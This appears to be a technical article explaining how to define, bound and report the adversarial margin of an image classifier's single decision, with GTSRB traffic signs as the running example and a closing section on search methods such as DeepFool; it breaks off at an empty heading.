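# How far a traffic sign image must be pushed before a classifier misclassifies it: measuring the margin of a single decision

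## What the margin of a single decision is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Driver-assistance systems use classifiers to recognise traffic signs. One component finds the sign in the camera's view, and a classifier then labels it as a stop sign, a speed limit or something else. Researchers have known since 2013 that a neural network that labels nearly all its test pictures correctly may change its answer after an alteration too slight for a person to notice. The size of the alteration needed depends on the picture. The margin of the classifier's decision about one picture is the size of the smallest alteration that changes its answer.

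For measurement, a classifier is a function f. Its input x is a list of pixel values, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. The function outputs one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The score gap is the highest score minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of all images for which this gap is zero, meaning the top two classes tie. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, with one or more regions per label.

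An adversarial example is an image that a slight change has moved across a classifier's decision boundary, so that the classifier mislabels it although a person would still read it correctly. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a German sign for "go right or straight" that a network relabels "go left or straight" after a change of Euclidean length 0.88.

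That sign comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It holds 51,840 cropped photographs in 43 classes, but only about 1,700 physical signs. Each sign contributes a "track" of 30 pictures from a single drive past it, so the margins of those 30 pictures are far from independent measurements. The signs range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels. Most classifiers accept only one input size, so their builders rescale every picture first, and the x whose margin we measure is the rescaled picture.

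The benchmark has 12,630 test images. Stallkamp and colleagues report that human test subjects averaged 98.84% correct on these, a committee of convolutional networks reached 99.46%, and a linear classifier using hand-designed edge features reached 95.68%. The top entry on the public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum is 99.71%. These percentages count correct labels and don't measure how close the correctly classified images lie to a decision boundary.

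### The distance to a different label

Write δ for a change to the image, so that x + δ is the changed image. The margin is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the label of x + δ differs from the label of x,

where x + δ must still be an image, with every value between 0 and 1. The true class of the sign appears nowhere in this definition. As Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, point out, one can therefore calculate the distance for unlabelled pictures too. It also follows that wrong decisions have margins. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, give these a minus sign, which is a sensible precaution: a classifier that takes a stop sign for a speed limit, and holds to that label under every small change, is stable in the worst way.

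The bars around δ stand for a norm, a rule for the size of a change. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

- L2, the Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )
- L∞, the largest change to any one pixel value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The L∞ and L2 norms can disagree widely about how much larger one change is than another. Brightening all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 1/255, a single step on the usual 8-bit scale, is a change of 0.004 in L∞ and 0.22 in L2. Switching only one value from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in both norms, which is 255 times as large as the first change in L∞ but less than five times as large in L2.

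A margin means little without its norm and scale, and published figures do not always make the scale clear. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) reports turning a GTSRB "80" sign into a "30" at an L2 distance of 0.06 and an L1 distance of 0.004, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. These cannot both be plain norms, because the L1 length of a change is never smaller than its L2 length. The distances look like averages per pixel value, judging by the paper's results on handwritten digits, where an attack that changes each of 784 pixels by up to 0.1 has an average L2 distance of 0.08, although the plain length would be above 2. On that reading, 0.06 corresponds to a plain L2 length of roughly 3.3 for a 32-by-32 colour image, nearly four times the 0.88 of Wu and colleagues, even though the reported figure is about fifteen times smaller.

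### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the margin can be computed with one division. Suppose an image x has two pixels, and the score gap between the winning class and the only other class increases by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and by 4 for each unit added to the second, so the gap's weights are (3, 4). If the gap at x is 1.2, a change must lower it by exactly 1.2 to reach the decision boundary.

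In L2, the gap shrinks fastest in the direction opposite the weights (3, 4). A step of length t in that direction lowers the gap by t times the Euclidean length of the weights, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the margin is 1.2/5 = 0.24. The resulting change is (−0.144, −0.192), which lowers the gap by 3 × 0.144 + 4 × 0.192 = 1.2. L∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel, so the most efficient step lowers both pixels by the full amount t. That lowers the gap by 3t + 4t = 7t, and the margin is 1.2/7 ≈ 0.17. The nearest image differs between the two norms, since the L2 solution changes the second pixel by 0.192, more than the L∞ solution changes either pixel.

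In general, each norm for measuring the change to the image is paired with a norm for measuring the weights: L2 with L2, and L∞ with L1, the sum of absolute weights. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, show that for linear classifiers this quotient is the exact distance to the boundary. They also account for the limits on pixel values, which can increase that distance. If the first pixel in the example is 0.1, it cannot fall by 0.144. It can contribute only 0.3 of the required 1.2, so the second pixel must contribute the other 0.9, and the L2 margin grows from 0.24 to about 0.246.

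The L∞ margin depends on the sum of the weights, which partly explains why invisible changes can be enough to cause a misclassification. Suppose a linear classifier takes 3,072 pixel values and gives each a weight of only 0.01. The weights add up to 30.7, so moving every value by 0.039, about ten steps out of 255, can remove a score gap of 1.2. Each value has little effect alone, but an adversary can push all of them in the wrong direction at once, which random noise almost never does.

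With 43 classes, the predicted class has 42 rivals, each at its own distance, and the margin is the smallest of these distances. The rival with the highest score is not always the nearest. A rival whose score is lower by 1.2, with weights of length 5, is 1.2/5 = 0.24 away, while one whose score is lower by 2.0, with weights of length 10, is 2.0/10 = 0.20 away.

Most modern networks are piecewise linear, so each image sits in a region where the scores are exactly linear, up to a constant. Etmann and colleagues prove that the linear formula, with the local slopes in place of the weights, gives the true L2 margin whenever this region extends as far as the decision boundary. In practice it usually does not, but on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they found that the linear value was still fairly close to the distances at which attacks succeeded. The linear value is therefore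 a quick estimate of the margin, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

### Slope, and why confidence misleads

A guarantee for curved functions needs the steepest slope, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz constant. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the winner and one rival, then a change of size ‖δ‖ alters that gap by at most L × ‖δ‖. The gap starts at some positive value g. It cannot reach zero before L × ‖δ‖ equals g, and so

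d(x) ≥ g / L,

where, with several rivals, one takes the smallest such quotient. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this for every norm from L1 to L∞ and illustrate it with a cone. Plot the gap against the change in a single pixel. From its value at x, the curve can fall no faster than a straight line of slope −L, and the point where that line meets zero is the guaranteed distance. In the two-pixel example L is 5 for L2 and 7 for L∞, and the inequality becomes an equality.

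Sometimes only a single constant K is available for the whole list of scores. The gap between two scores can then change by at most √2 × K per unit of L2 distance, so the divisor becomes √2 × K. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, derives the bound for any norm.

For a real network, the quotient may fall far below the true margin. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two reasons: a tight value of L is hard to compute, and even the correct L describes the worst case. Suppose the gap of 1.2 has a slope of 5 everywhere near x, but a slope of 50 far away in image space. A single global constant then guarantees 0.024, a tenth of the real distance. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this will be normal, because a good classifier should be nearly flat within each class and steep between classes. They instead bound the slope only inside a ball of radius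 R around x. The guarantee is then the smaller of g/L and R, where L is now the local bound and R is chosen to make the guarantee as large as possible. For networks with one hidden layer, on handwritten digits and small object photographs, the global constant yielded on average between 13% and 69% of the local guarantee, depending on the data and the training method.

The inequality also shows why a confident answer is not necessarily a safe one. Confidence normally means the softmax probability, which a network computes by exponentiating its scores and dividing each by their sum. With two classes and a gap of 1.2, it is 0.77. Multiplying both scores by ten raises it to 0.999994 without changing any image's label or moving the decision boundary. The gap is now 12, but the weights are (30, 40), with length 50, so the margin is still 12/50 = 0.24.

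A trained network classified an "80" sign with a confidence of 0.999964, but after Huang and colleagues altered the image, it labeled the sign "30" with a confidence of 0.99. The search took seconds. A stop sign classified with a confidence of 1.0 also became a "30", after about twenty minutes. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports the same confusion of 80 for 30 in a classifier made of decision trees, and likewise remarks that the model's confidence does not indicate its robustness. The scores of decision trees change in jumps, so they have no finite steepest slope and the inequality gives no useful bound on their margins. Those margins still exist, because the definition refers only to labels.

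When the slopes around two images are similar, the image with the larger score gap has the better guarantee. But the gap measures a difference in the classifier's output, and converting it into a distance between images requires the slope.

### One decision, or the average of many

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its risk, the probability that it mislabels a picture from the expected mix of inputs. More recently, some have averaged the distance to the nearest misclassification over a test set. Huang and colleagues instead define safety for an individual decision, observing that an image classifier has no formal specification beyond agreeing with human perception. Their definition uses an image x, a region around x in which every image must have the same class, and a set of permitted manipulations, such as scratches or a change of camera angle. The decision is safe if no permitted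 manipulation changes the label within the region. If the region is a ball of radius r and every change is permitted, the decision is safe exactly when the margin exceeds r.

The margin of a single decision is the natural measure for a vehicle, because a controller acts on the label of the sign ahead, and a large margin on yesterday's yield sign doesn't make up for a small one on today's stop sign. Its weak point is that the user has to choose a region around the image, assuming that a person would read every image in it the same way. That assumption fails if the region is too large. Hein and Andriushchenko took an image of a handwritten 1 and looked for the smallest change that would alter its label in each of three networks. In two of them the label changed at L2 distances of 1.1 and 1.2, with the digit still plainly a 1. In the third, which they had trained so that its outputs change slowly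 with the input, the label changed only at 2.6. By then the image lay between a 1 and an 8, so the new label was not an error. Once an image has changed enough that a person would read it differently, a larger margin is a fault.

A fair objection to focusing on single images is that no car will ever meet exactly the same pixels again. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the related point that designers typically care about all the relevant inputs, not just one. The customary summary is robust accuracy, the share of test images that stay correctly classified under every change up to one fixed size ε. It is useful, but it doesn't reveal the individual margins, from which robust accuracy can be computed at every ε. For example, two networks could both have 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ size of 2/255, with those 90% of images having margins of 2.1/255 in the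 first network and 20/255 in the second. At 3/255, the first network's robust accuracy would drop to zero, while the second's would stay at 90%.

An overall score also doesn't show where the fragile decisions are. GTSRB includes any class with at least nine signs, so a class can have as few as 270 pictures, half a percent of the total. A network could be fragile on every picture in such a class and lose only half a point. Ordinary errors already cluster this way. Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of the winning committee's mistakes to one overexposed right-of-way sign.

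Averaging the margins themselves causes a different problem. Wu and Yu trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and tracked its margins during training. The smallest margin in the training set kept rising while the average kept falling, even after the model had stopped making training errors. The model therefore became more robust as measured by the smallest margin and less robust as measured by the average.

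### Other names for the same distance

Several research communities arrived at this quantity separately, and their terms differ in small ways that matter when one compares results.

| Term | Source | How it relates to d(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum adversarial distortion, or the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation | Weng and colleagues | The same, in any norm from L1 to L∞ |
| Individual margin | Wu and Yu | The same, with a minus sign for wrong labels |
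| Maximum safe radius | Wu and colleagues | The same, up to a preset search distance |
| Pointwise robustness, local adversarial robustness | Huang and colleagues | A yes-or-no property: d(x) exceeds a given radius |
| Critical ε | Verification researchers, among them a group in Leiden that has measured it on German traffic signs | L∞ only, for correct decisions: the largest change up to which a proof holds |

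The word "margin" itself is a trap. Many authors, including those of *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use it for the score gap.

### Bounds from above and below

For deep networks, the minimum in the definition generally can't be computed exactly. The decision boundaries are not flat, the space has thousands of dimensions, and Wu and Yu note that computing the distance is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computation required can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Instead, one can compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin.

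Searching for misclassified images gives an upper bound on the margin. If the search finds an image at distance u from x that the classifier labels differently, the margin is at most u. A better search may find a closer one and lower the bound. Failing to find a closer one does not prove that the margin equals u, because the search may have missed it.

The lower bound is a distance below which it has been proved that no change, including untested ones, alters the label. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) states the condition in terms of scores. The decision holds throughout the ball of radius ε if the smallest gap to any rival's score, taken over the whole ball, is positive. The simplest proof divides the gap by the steepest slope, which must itself be a proven bound. Weng and colleagues estimate the slope from randomly sampled gradients.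 This works for large networks, but it only estimates a lower bound and carries no guarantee. A verifier is a program that attempts sharper proofs or finds a counterexample.

The distance between the best lower and the best upper bound is the verification gap, and it can be very large. For one handwritten digit, Wu and colleagues' tool DeepGame had, after a few iterations, an L2 lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84, which is more than 200 times larger. When the gap is that wide, the ranking of two networks may depend on which bound is used. Hein and Andriushchenko trained small networks on GTSRB with different regularisation methods, which are meant to reduce overfitting. The network trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) looked more robust than the one trained with weight decay (penalising large weights) by the upper bounds, but slightly less robust by the lower bounds.

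Robust accuracy is uncertain in the same way. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats the true value as known only to lie between the share of images with a proof of robustness and the share that survived attack. For a single sign, suppose the decision must withstand every change up to a size r. It does if the lower bound on its margin is at least r, and it does not if a misclassified image has been found at distance r or less. When r falls between the two bounds, only a closer counterexample or a stronger proof can show whether the decision is safe.

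## Choosing the images, the unit of distance and the margin required

Testing whether a classifier's decision stays the same under every change up to a size r requires choosing which images to test, in what form the classifier receives them, what counts as a change, and how to set r. Some of these choices change what the published number measures, and the rest change only its value.

### Which images to measure

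Testers usually measure margins only for pictures that the network labels correctly, but this can distort comparisons between networks. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, present three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. On GTSRB, the classifier for 64-by-64 pictures is right 96.45% of the time and the one for 30-by-30 pictures 81.54%. If a tester measured each on its own correct decisions, almost a fifth of the pictures would be left out for the weaker network, probably including the hardest, and its average margin would look better than it should. It is fairer to use only pictures that both networks label correctly, or to give every wrong decision a margin of zero.

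The classes are so unequal in size that the sampling method matters. A random sample of 100 test images has about a 60% chance of missing any given class of the smallest size. Drawing ten images from each class covers every class with 430 measurements, but an overall average must then be reweighted if it is to reflect the benchmark's class proportions. The ten images should also show ten different physical signs. This is easy to arrange in the training set because its images are grouped by track, according to the official *GTSRB dataset* page.

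Verification contests choose pictures to compare verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a GTSRB test with three random pictures for each of Postovan and Erașcu's three networks and five sizes of change for each picture, which makes 45 questions. Three pictures per network are too few to represent the 43 classes. Another test in the same contest, on small photographs, leaves out pictures for which a strong attack finds a misclassification and pictures that a simple verifier can already settle. The remaining cases are good for ranking verifiers, but the share of them that a verifier proves does not indicate the network's typical margin.

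### Crop and resolution

A GTSRB image includes a border of about 10% around the sign, with a minimum of five pixels. In a 30-by-30 image with a five-pixel border on each side, the sign covers at most 400 of the 900 pixels, and an adversary may also change the 500 in the border. Cropping the border prevents this, but it also changes the classifier's input, so the result is the margin of a different decision.

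Doubling a picture's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the L2 length of any change to the picture but leaves its L∞ size the same. L2 distances between real photographs grow in much the same way. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, rescaled CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured the L2 distance between the two closest pictures with different labels. It rose from 2.16 at 26 by 26 pixels to 2.84 at 34 by 34, a factor of 1.32, while the width grew by a factor of 1.31.

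### Converting between units

If each of n values changes by ε, the L2 length of the change is √(n × ε²), or ε√n. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 1/255 gives a length of √3072/255 ≈ 0.22, and changing each by 8/255 gives about 1.74. The other rows of the table are for the input sizes of the three networks in the competition.

| Picture size | Values | L2 length if every value changes by 1/255 | L2 length if every value changes by 8/255 |
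|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 2,700 | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 0.33 | 2.61 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.43 | 3.48 |

An L2 margin of 1.7 would therefore be equivalent to changing every pixel value by 8/255 in the 32-by-32 image, but by only 4/255 in the 64-by-64 one.

These conversions hold only for an even change. In general, the L∞ margin is at most the L2 margin and at least the L2 margin divided by √n. Suppose a verifier proves that no change of L2 length below 0.88 alters the label of a 32-by-32 picture. The L∞ margin is then at least 0.88/55.4 ≈ 0.016, or four grey levels out of 255. If a search instead finds a misclassified picture at an L2 distance of 0.88, we know from that distance only that the L∞ margin is at most 0.88, which is most of the range from black to white. Anyone who has the misclassified picture can measure its largest change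 directly, which is a good reason to publish the pictures along with their distances.

Even within L∞, authors express the same distance on different scales. Postovan and Erașcu use raw pixel values from 0 to 255, so with ε = 10, or 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 24 may move between 14 and 34. Their smallest ε, 1, is one grey level, whereas on the 0-to-1 scale an ε of 1 would permit every possible picture. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) counts in steps of 1/256, which is almost the same as one grey level (1/255). *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) scales its pictures to run from −1 to 1, which makes every distance twice as large as on the 0-to-1 scale.

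Distances are harder to convert when the inputs are standardised. Many programs subtract the average brightness of each colour channel and divide by that channel's standard deviation before passing the image to the network. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 becomes 0.125. If the blue channel has a standard deviation of 0.20, the same limit of 0.125 allows a change of only 6.4/255 in blue. A single L∞ limit in standardised units therefore corresponds to a different brightness limit in each channel, and no single factor converts it back.

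### Which changed pictures count as images

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that, in practice, every value in a changed picture must lie between 0 and 1 and be one of the grey levels that an image file can store, usually 256. They drop both conditions to simplify their analysis. Lower bounds on the distance still hold for valid pictures, because the nearest misclassified point can't be farther away than the nearest misclassified picture. Upper bounds may fail, because a misclassified point might have a pixel at −0.1, for example, and the nearest valid picture that is misclassified may be farther away.

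Rounding to whole grey levels moves each value by up to half a level. Over 3,072 values this can add up to an L2 distance of 0.11, enough to move a picture back across the decision boundary. A tester who requires whole grey levels therefore has to run the classifier again on the rounded picture.

The condition matters most when margins are very small. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* tests CIFAR-10 pictures with an L∞ limit of 0.2/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most a fifth of a grey level. For at least nine of the 22 correctly classified pictures, a solver found a point within this limit that the network mislabels. These points are evidence about the network's function, but no 8-bit image file could contain them, because 8-bit pixel values can only change by whole grey levels.

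Whether to require whole grey levels depends on the software between camera and classifier. A camera typically delivers whole levels, but rescaling a sign to 32 by 32 pixels produces fractions unless the program rounds them. If it does, the number of possible pictures is finite, and Huang and colleagues use this to justify an exhaustive search in steps. There can still be too many pictures to check one by one, since up to 3 to the power 3,072 of them, a number with 1,466 digits, lie within one grey level of a 32-by-32 original.

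### Any wrong class, or only a dangerous one

The margin defined so far is untargeted, because any new label counts. A targeted margin is the distance to the nearest picture that receives one particular wrong label, such as 80 for a 30 sign. It is never smaller than the untargeted margin. The earlier linear example had one rival at 0.24 and another at 0.20, so the untargeted margin is 0.20. If only the first rival would cause an accident, the margin that matters for safety is 0.24.

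For a picture of class 38, "keep right", the file that Postovan and Erașcu give to a verifier lists 42 conditions, one for each other class. The decision fails if any of those classes scores at least as high as class 38. To ask only about class 39, "keep left", one could delete the other 41 conditions. The remaining test is slightly too strict, because "keep left" can overtake "keep right" while a third class outscores both. A proof that "keep left" never overtakes "keep right" still gives a valid lower bound on the targeted margin, but a counterexample counts only if "keep left" outscores every other class.

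Between these extremes, a tester can specify a set of acceptable labels. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, count a network as robust if any change of label stays within this set. They fill the set by polling other networks, but for traffic signs a safety engineer could choose the labels by hand. The engineer would have to judge up to 1,806 ordered pairs of classes. The order matters because reading 30 as 80 could lead to speeding in a town, while reading 80 as 30 may cause hard braking in fast traffic. These judgements can be wrong, and the resulting margin is always at least as large as the untargeted one, so the untargeted margin should be reported too.

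### The ceiling on a meaningful margin

The required size r must be at least as large as the disturbances that the vehicle must tolerate, such as camera noise. Rotation, lighting and stickers need separate measures. The signs themselves limit how large r can be. If two pictures with different correct labels are a distance D apart, and the classifier labels both correctly, its answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them. If the answer first changes at a distance t from the first picture, that picture's margin is at most t and the second's is at most D − t, so the two margins together cannot exceed D. If the same r applies to every picture, it can therefore be at most half the distance between the closest two pictures with different correct labels.

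Kienitz and colleagues argue that for photographs, even half the distance between the closest differently labelled pair is too large a margin to require. For each picture, they take as many of its nearest neighbours from another class as the picture has values, and find the weighted average of those neighbours that lies closest to the picture. The smallest such distance in the collection, R*, is the largest change they consider feasible. In CIFAR-10, the closest differently labelled pair is 2.75 apart in L2, so half the distance is 1.38, but R* is only 0.58. Most of the weighted averages at such distances are blurs with no clearly recognisable object, so it makes little sense to require a classifier to keep its answer on them. For handwritten digits, R* is 1.65 and half the distance is 1.20, so half the distance is the stricter limit.

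R* is best read as a warning level. In CIFAR-10, only 132 of about 450,000 combinations of a picture and a rival class have a blend closer than 1.38. Training on such blends with the original label lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures but raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 52% to 60%. The ceiling for a single decision depends on the picture's own distance to its rivals, which is at least the minimum over the collection and may be much larger.

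Pixels and colour values are easy to confuse, as the paper's own conversion to L∞ shows. Kienitz and colleagues computed R* over all 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 picture, but their conversion counts only its 1,024 pixels. They calculate that a change of 4/255 would have to affect 1,360 pixels to reach R*, which is more than the picture has, so the change appears to stay below the ceiling.(Changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 gives an L2 length of 0.87, well above the R* of 0.58.)

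They did not compute the ceiling for traffic signs. Computing it requires only the images, not a trained network, but the result depends on the lighting, because halving the contrast of two images halves the distance between them. Suppose that, at 32 by 32 pixels, turning a 3 into an 8 by closing the two gaps on its left means changing ten pixels, or 30 values across the three colour channels. On a well-lit sign, where the digits differ from the background by 0.6, the change has an L2 length of √30 × 0.6 ≈ 3.3. On a sign in deep shade, where they differ by only 0.1, the length is 0.55. A classifier with an L2 margin of 1.74 on the shaded 30 would therefore still classify the sign as a 30 after it had been changed to an 80.

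### Can a classifier be too insensitive?

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, treat this as the counterpart of an adversarial example, an error in which the picture's meaning changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. They built a network that can also run backwards and used it to combine the class scores of one photograph with the remaining information from another. This produced pictures of plainly different things with exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities. They did not limit the size of the change. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied changes within the limits that robustness researchers use and found that networks trained to withstand small changes were more prone to this error than ordinary ones.

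A margin can be too large, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change after which people would assign the picture x to a different class. A classifier that keeps its label beyond ε*(x) must be wrong about at least one picture. They altered 100 digits with a program and 50 by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and asked 40 people to label a mix of altered and original digits. At least 70% of the participants agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones. A network proven to be 87% accurate under every change up to 0.4 agreed with the participants on 63% of the automatic set and 12% of the manual set. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for pictures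 that people now read as a different digit.

A change of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, and the largest change in the GTSRB competition is 15, so these percentages don't carry over to traffic signs. For smaller changes, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that its best network misread after attacks of up to 8/255. Based on readings of the attacked pictures by three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4, the study classes 727 as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. The count is rough with so few readers, but it suggests that the widely used requirement of 8/255 exceeds the ceiling for about 7% of the 10,000 test pictures.

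But these classifiers met a badly chosen requirement. Huang and colleagues' definition of safety already rules out regions where the true label changes, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the standard definition of robustness also assumes that changes to the image preserve the true label. If r stays below ε*(x), the classifier is right to give the same answer throughout the region.

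The reply is sound, but the user must still decide which changes preserve a sign's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always placed pictures with the same meaning closer together than pictures with different meanings would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. For example, brightening every pixel value of the 30 sign by 20/255 has an L2 length of 4.35 and leaves the sign a 30, while closing the gaps in the well-lit 3 has a length of only 3.3 and turns the sign into an 80. Any L2 radius that includes the first change therefore also includes the second. L∞ works better here because the changes have sizes of 0.08 and 0.6, so a radius between those values includes only the brightening.

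In practice, people have to look at the pictures before the tester fixes r. The tester can blend each sign towards its nearest differently labelled neighbours, show people the results at distance r, and reduce r until they still recognise the original sign. People should also inspect the nearest misclassified picture, because a short distance is not the network's fault if the new label is justified. When Afzal and colleagues checked a verifier's counterexamples by hand, they found the new label justified for 79 of 695 on one network for handwritten digits and 35 of 615 on one for CIFAR-10.

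Choosing r carefully does not fully answer the objection. Tramèr and colleagues found that training networks against even changes smaller than 0.1 made them more likely to miss larger changes that alter an image's meaning. Measuring a margin inside a safe region cannot reveal this problem. Detecting it requires a separate test that turns the 3 into an 8 and checks that the classifier's answer changes to 80.

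### What a reported margin must state

- How the tester chose the pictures, how many came from each class and each physical sign, and whether any dropped out later.
- How wrong decisions enter the figures.
- The crop, and the input size in pixels and in values.
- The norm and the scale of the pixel values, with L∞ sizes also in grey levels out of 255.
- Whether changed pictures stay in range and use whole grey levels, and whether the tester ran the classifier again after rounding.
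- Which wrong labels count, with the untargeted margin beside any targeted one.
- Whether the figure is an upper bound, a proven lower bound or an estimate.
- The required size r, the reason for it, and how people read the pictures at that distance.

A complete entry for a single picture could read as follows. The picture is a 30 sign from the GTSRB test set, correctly classified, with the full crop rescaled to 32 by 32 pixels in colour. Any wrong label counts as a misclassification. Pixel values must stay in range and in whole grey levels, and the label is checked after rounding. A proof shows that the L∞ margin is at least 2/255, and a search shows that it is at most 5/255. The required margin is 3/255, to cover camera noise, and all five readers still saw a 30 at that size. The result is undecided because the required margin lies between the two bounds.

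## Searching for the nearest misclassified image

The distance from x to any picture that the classifier labels differently is an upper bound on the margin of x. A photograph of some other sign gives such a bound, but one too large to be useful. To find a closer picture, a search program uses the score gap, which shrinks gradually as the picture approaches the decision boundary, whereas the label stays the same until the picture crosses it. The gradient of the gap, the list of its slopes for all the pixel values, points in the direction in which the gap grows fastest, so the program changes the pixels in the opposite direction. A forward pass through the network computes the scores for one picture, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Researchers measure how much computation a search takes by counting these passes.

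### Penalty methods

A search has to bring the gap down to zero and also keep the change small. Szegedy and colleagues, in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner, in 2017, combined the two aims in a single sum and let an optimiser reduce it. Brau and colleagues, who describe both methods, use a version in which the sum is

‖δ‖ + c × max(gap at x + δ, 0),

where c is the penalty for each unit of score gap that remains.

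The linear two-pixel example, with a gap of 1.2 and a steepest slope of 5, shows the effect of c. If c is 0.1, the sum is 0.12 at the original picture and 0.24 at the decision boundary, so the optimiser stays at the original. If c is 0.5, the sum is 0.6 at the original and still 0.24 at the boundary, so the optimiser moves to the boundary. The switch happens at c = 1/5, the reciprocal of the slope. For a real network, nobody knows this value beforehand, so the program repeats the optimisation for a series of values of c. When c is far too large, the size of the change hardly affects the sum, and the steps may repeatedly cross the boundary without settling near it.

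The search must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid picture. Szegedy and colleagues used an optimiser that enforces these limits. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel value as a function of a new variable, with a function whose output always lies in that range. They also compared several formulas for the second term and found that the score gap worked best. Penalty searches find close pictures but are slow. Brau and colleagues, for example, allow up to 10,000 steps for each value of c and narrow c down in 12 rounds.

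### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, do without a penalty. Their method treats the network as if it were linear around the current picture, jumps to where the boundary would then lie, and repeats. With two classes and a score gap g, each jump is

δᵢ = − g(xᵢ) × ∇g(xᵢ) / ‖∇g(xᵢ)‖²,

where xᵢ is the current picture and ∇g(xᵢ) is the gradient of the gap there. The length of the jump is the gap divided by the length of the gradient, which is the margin formula for a linear classifier. The program stops when the label changes and adds up the jumps. It then usually multiplies the total by about 1.02, so that the final picture lies just beyond the boundary.

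A small curved example shows how this goes wrong. Take two pixels that both start at 0.5, call the changes to them a and b, and suppose the gap is 1.2 + 3a + 4b + 10a². At the start the gap is 1.2 and the gradient is (3, 4), as in the linear example, so the first jump is again (−0.144, −0.192), with length 0.24. That jump reached the boundary in the linear example, but here the curved term adds 10 × 0.144² ≈ 0.207, so a gap of about 0.207 remains.

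At the new point, the slope for the first pixel is 3 − 20 × 0.144 = 0.12, and the slope for the second is still 4. The second jump is −0.207 × (0.12, 4)/16.01 ≈ (−0.002, −0.052). The total change is now (−0.146, −0.244), and the remaining gap is 0.00002. Multiplying the total change by 1.02 moves the image across the boundary, to a distance of 0.290 from the original.

The nearest point on the boundary is (−0.084, −0.255), at a distance of 0.268, so DeepFool's bound is 8% too large. The first jump lowered the first pixel too far, and the second jump barely corrected it. DeepFool stops once it has crossed the boundary and doesn't search along it for a closer point. The first linear estimate, 0.24, was smaller than the true margin, so it was not an upper bound.

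With more than two classes, the program computes the linear estimate for every rival class and moves towards the nearest. To find the nearest, it divides the difference in scores by the length of the difference in gradients for each rival and chooses the smallest result, a rule given in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020). For L∞, the program uses the L∞ formula for linear classifiers instead. When DeepFool found no small change for a picture, Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to it and tried again. After a restart, the bound must be the distance from the original picture, not the noisy one.

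*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that if the network already mislabels a picture, moving it to the nearest boundary may correct the error. If it does, the distance is still a margin as defined here, but the resulting picture is not an adversarial example.

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track margins during training. On small pictures of clothing, the average distance it found peaked after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. The result is plausible, but DeepFool's distances are only upper bounds on the margins. If training also changes how far DeepFool overshoots the nearest misclassified point, part of the trend may come from the search rather than the margins.

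### Methods that adjust a radius

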